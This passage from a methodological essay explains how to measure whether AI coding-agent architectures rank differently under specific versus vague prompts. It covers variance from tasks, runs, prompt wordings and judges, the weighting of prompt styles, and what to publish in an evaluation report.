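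*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes two more checks that suit this problem. One, a null test, compares two samples from the same model. An evaluator could run architecture A twice, label the second set of runs "B" and calculate the interaction. If the result is often far from zero, something in the procedure is wrong. The other check sets limits in advance for a negligible difference. If the limit is 3 points, the evaluator can report a negligible interaction only when the whole confidence interval lies between −3 and +3. With 381 tasks and the assumed standard deviation, the interval is about 12 points wide, so even a result near zero would be inconclusive.

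### Why more tasks help more than repeated runs

Running a task again reduces only the noise from a system's varying answers. It does nothing about the chance that the chosen tasks happen to suit one system. If the evaluator runs each version K times on n tasks, then

variance of the average = (variance between tasks + variance between runs ÷ K) ÷ n.

More tasks shrink both parts, and more runs shrink only the second. Suppose the assumed variance of 0.36 (0.6²) consists of 0.12 from tasks and 0.24 from runs:

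| Tasks | Runs of each version | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 8.7 points |
| 48 | 3 | 6.5 points |
| 48 | Unlimited | 5.0 points |
| 144 | 1 | 5.0 points |

Running each of 48 tasks three times takes as much computing as running 144 tasks once, but leaves a larger error. Even unlimited runs of the 48 tasks would only reduce the error to that of a single run of the 144. To detect a 3-point interaction, the evaluator would need about 1,050 tasks, even with unlimited runs of each.

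The first few repeats help more on some benchmarks than on others. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways of using a fixed budget on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding questions first and then, when those ran out, adding wordings.

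Wang's results give more support for repeating runs. In most of the comparisons, variation in the answers to the same question added more noise than the choice of questions. For two versions of one model on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the error from varying answers, so averaging several runs made small differences much easier to detect. Two architectures built on the same model may be similar enough to benefit from repeated runs too.

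Tasks with the same average score can differ in how much results vary from question to question and how much they vary when the same question is repeated. NIST gives the example of two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but varied more from question to question. When judging logical arguments, they varied more on the same question, so repeating questions would help more with that set.

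A pilot of perhaps 30 tasks with five runs each can estimate both parts. Besides computing time, each new task needs a reference specification, tests and several checked prompts. A sensible compromise for many evaluators is to write as many tasks as they can and run each about three times.

Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions with varying confidence, and a temperature of zero makes every answer a certain pass or failure. This removes the noise between runs but triples the variance between questions, which repeated runs cannot reduce.

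### Why each style needs several wordings

If an evaluator writes one specific and one vague version of each task, a change in the gap between two systems could come from the missing detail or from an accident of phrasing. Several wordings with the same content separate the two. Suppose the evaluator writes three wordings of each style and measures A's lead over B, in points (the figures are invented):

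| Style | First wording | Second wording | Third wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Vague | −2 | −14 | −8 | −8 |

The interaction is 12 points. An evaluator who used only one wording of each style could have found anything from 5 to 19 points. The spread between wordings gives a standard error of 3.5 points, so phrasing alone is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Some of that spread is noise between runs, which the null test described earlier can help estimate.

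A prompt's wording can favour one system, and adding tasks doesn't always remove that bias. If a different person phrases each task, the effects of wording mostly average out. But if one model rewrites all the tasks from the same instructions, its habits appear in every prompt. Suppose these habits typically shift the gap between systems by 2 points for each style. With 381 tasks, they would raise the standard error from 3.1 points to 4.2, and adding more tasks would not remove the error they contribute. Using four independently written sets of prompts would reduce the standard error to 3.4.

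Messing shows that ignoring this source of error makes 95% intervals too narrow. When a single model judge compared chatbot answers using a single prompt, the intervals contained the average over all prompts and judges only 78% of the time once the sample reached 2,000. The larger sample had narrowed the interval around the result for that one prompt and judge, which can differ from the overall average.

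The wordings being compared must have the same content. Messing wrote five for MMLU but dropped one that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, because many replies to it were cut off. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the other four, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the final estimate. If the fifth had been included and its cut-off replies marked wrong, wording would have accounted for 70%. An evaluator who mistook the missing instruction for a change of phrasing would have reported that the model was very sensitive to phrasing.

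Messing also counts harnesses as prompt variants, which is useful for ranking models. Messing reanalysed results for 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The published intervals reflect only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and they separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. After Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and harness, the intervals separated none. In a comparison of architectures, however, the harness is part of what the evaluator is testing, so only variation in wording counts as noise.

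When a model grades the answers, the choice of judge can matter more than the prompt's wording. On a safety benchmark, Messing found that differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and the main effect of wording for less than 0.5%. Answers to vague prompts often need a model to grade them, so using several judges may help more than using several wordings. Wording may matter more for ambiguous tasks that require open-ended reasoning, which none of Messing's demonstrations used.

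The evaluator should choose the wordings in advance and average the scores over all of them. If a system's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across wordings, its best score out of ten wordings will be about 3 points above its average. According to Messing, Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public leaderboard and published only the top scorer, which exploits noise in the same way as reporting only the best wording.

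### Are newer models still sensitive to phrasing?

The idea of testing several prompts comes from research in 2023 and 2024. Messing reports that Sclar and colleagues found formatting alone could change a model's accuracy by up to 76 points. Mizrahi and colleagues then found large differences in performance between paraphrased instructions and called for evaluations with multiple prompts. PromptEval, from Polo and colleagues, reduced the computation this requires by estimating the distribution of a model's accuracy over many prompts.

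Later work found much smaller effects of formatting in large models. Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, varied spacing, capital letters and punctuation on ten classification and multiple-choice tasks. The difference between the best and worst format averaged 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16 to 19 points for two small open models. On individual tasks, the two large models still varied by as much as 8 to 10 points. Taking the majority answer across several formats cut their average differences to 1.8 and 2.8 points, respectively.

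Typos cause more trouble. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, changed the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table gives the average drop in points for the most harmful change of each kind:

| Model | Typos, spacing and word changes | Characters added around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
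| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases, so an ordinary user's typos would usually have a smaller effect. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning. Among six open models, a single change to the prompts altered the ranking in 63% of cases. But each model answered each version only once, so rerunning the same prompts would probably have produced some of those ranking changes too. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their estimate of prompt sensitivity an upper bound.

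GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are about a year old, and none of these studies shows how the current leading models respond. *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, by Xie, Liang and colleagues, found across 132,000 prompt variants that higher average performance goes with less variation between wordings. Newer models should therefore vary less, although part of the pattern may arise because scores close to 100% have little room to vary.

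Answer scoring caused much of the prompt effect reported in older studies. *Flaw or Artifact?* compared automatic scoring rules with a model judge on 12 prompt templates. On a set of science questions, the small model Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90% under the automatic rules, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points under those rules and 0.5 points with the model judge. With the judge, the average correlation between the model rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the automatic rules could recognise equivalent expressions, rankings were about equally stable with both methods, so a model judge isn't essential.

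Pecher and colleagues compared minimal prompts with full ones and found that missing instructions explain another part of the variation. They also found that adding two worked examples for each possible answer reduced the variation most consistently. A sample run in a specific tracker prompt could have a similar effect, which would make results steadier on specific prompts than on vague ones.

A small average effect can hide large effects on single questions. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, asked GPT-4o each of a set of difficult science questions 100 times, with prompts beginning with either "Please" or "I order you to". On some questions, the politer wording raised or lowered accuracy by up to 60 percentage points, but the differences balanced out over the whole set. Averages over many tasks are therefore a safer basis for conclusions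 about wording than a result on one task.

Most of this research used multiple-choice questions. The closest evidence for coding agents comes from RealSWE, which found that casual phrasing had no significant effect when the prompts contained the same information. Two or three wordings per style are probably enough for a first test, with more if the pilot shows that one wording changes the gap between systems.

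### How much each style should count

Once the evaluator has reliable scores for each style, combining them raises a question that more data can't answer. Consider these invented scores:

| System | Specific | Semi-vague | Vague | Equal weights | Weights of ½, ¼ and ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 45 | 20 | 45.0 | 51.25 |
| B | 62 | 47 | 30 | 46.3 | 50.25 |

With equal weights, B leads by 1.3 points. If specific prompts count for half and the other two styles for a quarter each, A leads by 1.0 point on the same results.

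Equal weighting implies that a third of requests are specific, a third semi-vague and a third vague, so it needs a justification like any other weighting. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) make the same point about individual questions in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*. When they replaced equal weights with others on four established benchmarks, scores shifted by up to 10% and a model's rank by up to 5 places out of 14.

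The weights should match the mix of requests that the benchmark is meant to represent. Weights based on RealSWE's count of developers' first messages would fall mostly on sparse prompts. A company whose planning tool turns every request into a detailed document before coding starts should give more weight to specific prompts. If nobody knows the mix, the evaluator can publish the mix at which the leading system changes. In this example, if semi-vague and vague prompts share the remaining weight equally, A leads when specific prompts make up more than about 43% of requests.

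Ailem and colleagues also tried random weights to see how results vary across all possible choices. If we do the same with the table, A leads under 36% of all possible weightings and B under 64%. These shares show that the result depends on the weights. They don't mean that B has a 64% chance of being better, because some weightings are much more realistic than others.

With a stated mix, the evaluator can finally calculate the architecture bias:

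bias = A's lead on the benchmark − A's lead with the stated mix.

If the benchmark contains only specific prompts, A leads by 8 points. If half of real requests are specific and a quarter belong to each of the other styles, A should lead by 1.0, so the benchmark has a bias of 7 points in A's favour. When there are only two styles and the benchmark uses only the specific one, the formula reduces to

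bias = share of vague requests × interaction effect.

An interaction of 12 points therefore produces a bias of 6 points if half of real requests are vague, and 1.2 points if a tenth are. If the share of vague requests is known, the standard error shrinks by the same factor.

The evaluator should choose the weights and the comparison before seeing the scores. Four harnesses form six pairs, and with six kinds of incomplete request there are 36 possible interactions. If none were real, about two would still look significant by chance at the 5% level.

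### What to publish

Standards for reporting evaluations are still developing. NIST announced a draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and asked for comments until March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists analysis and reporting as the last of the guide's three stages. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI evaluation bodies, considers many of its recommended practices suitable for agents, but leaves agent evaluations out of scope because they raise further questions about reliability, harness design and the test environment.

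For a comparison of architectures, readers need at least the following:

| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Scores by style | Every system's score on every style, and the result of each run on each task |
| Prompts | The full text of every wording, who or what wrote it, and which checked requirements it states |
| Systems | Versions of the model and harness, effort setting, tools, limits, and any instructions the harness adds |
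| Questions | Whether systems may ask, how many facts they may obtain, and how the simulated user works |
| Grading | The tests or rubric for each style, and the judge model if there is one |
| Weights | The mix of styles, the reason for it, and the mix at which the lead changes |
| Uncertainty | The numbers of tasks, wordings and runs, and a confidence interval for each interaction |

The result of each run is most useful to other researchers because it lets them apply their own weights, calculate errors task by task and check whether a few tasks produced the whole effect. The report should also state what its intervals cover. Messing notes that SWE-bench publishes scores without any interval, and advises readers to treat intervals based only on repeated runs as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

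### Judging a report that used one prompt style

Most published comparisons use only one prompt style, but a reader can still learn something from them. The reader can start by comparing a few prompts with the grader. If the prompts state everything the tests check, the scores are for specific prompts, regardless of how the benchmark is described. The missing styles hardly matter if the reader's own requests look similar to those prompts.

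Next, the reader can check whether the lead is larger than the noise. Wang's rule of thumb estimates the standard error of the gap between two systems as the square root of p(1 − p) ÷ n, where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. If both systems solve about half of 500 tasks in single runs, the standard error is 2.2 points and the 95% margin is about ±4.4 points. A 4-point lead would therefore be uncertain even for readers who write only specific prompts.

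If the lead is larger than the noise, the reader can work out how big an interaction would have to be to reverse it:

interaction needed = lead ÷ share of requests in the missing style.

If A leads by 6 points on specific prompts and half of the reader's requests are vague, an interaction of more than 12 points would put B ahead overall. The average interaction between NanoBot and OpenClaw in AM-Bench was 15.2 points, so such a reversal is possible. If only a tenth of the requests are vague, the interaction would have to exceed 60 points, so the reader can be fairly confident that A is ahead.

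The reader should also check whether either system has a way to recover details missing from a prompt. If the benchmark's prompts left out no details, that system's score is weak evidence of how well it recovers them.

A small trial on the reader's own vague requests can reveal a system that handles them very badly, but it can't reliably separate two systems that are nearly equal. With 50 requests and one run per system, the same rule gives a margin of about ±14 points when the systems succeed about half the time.
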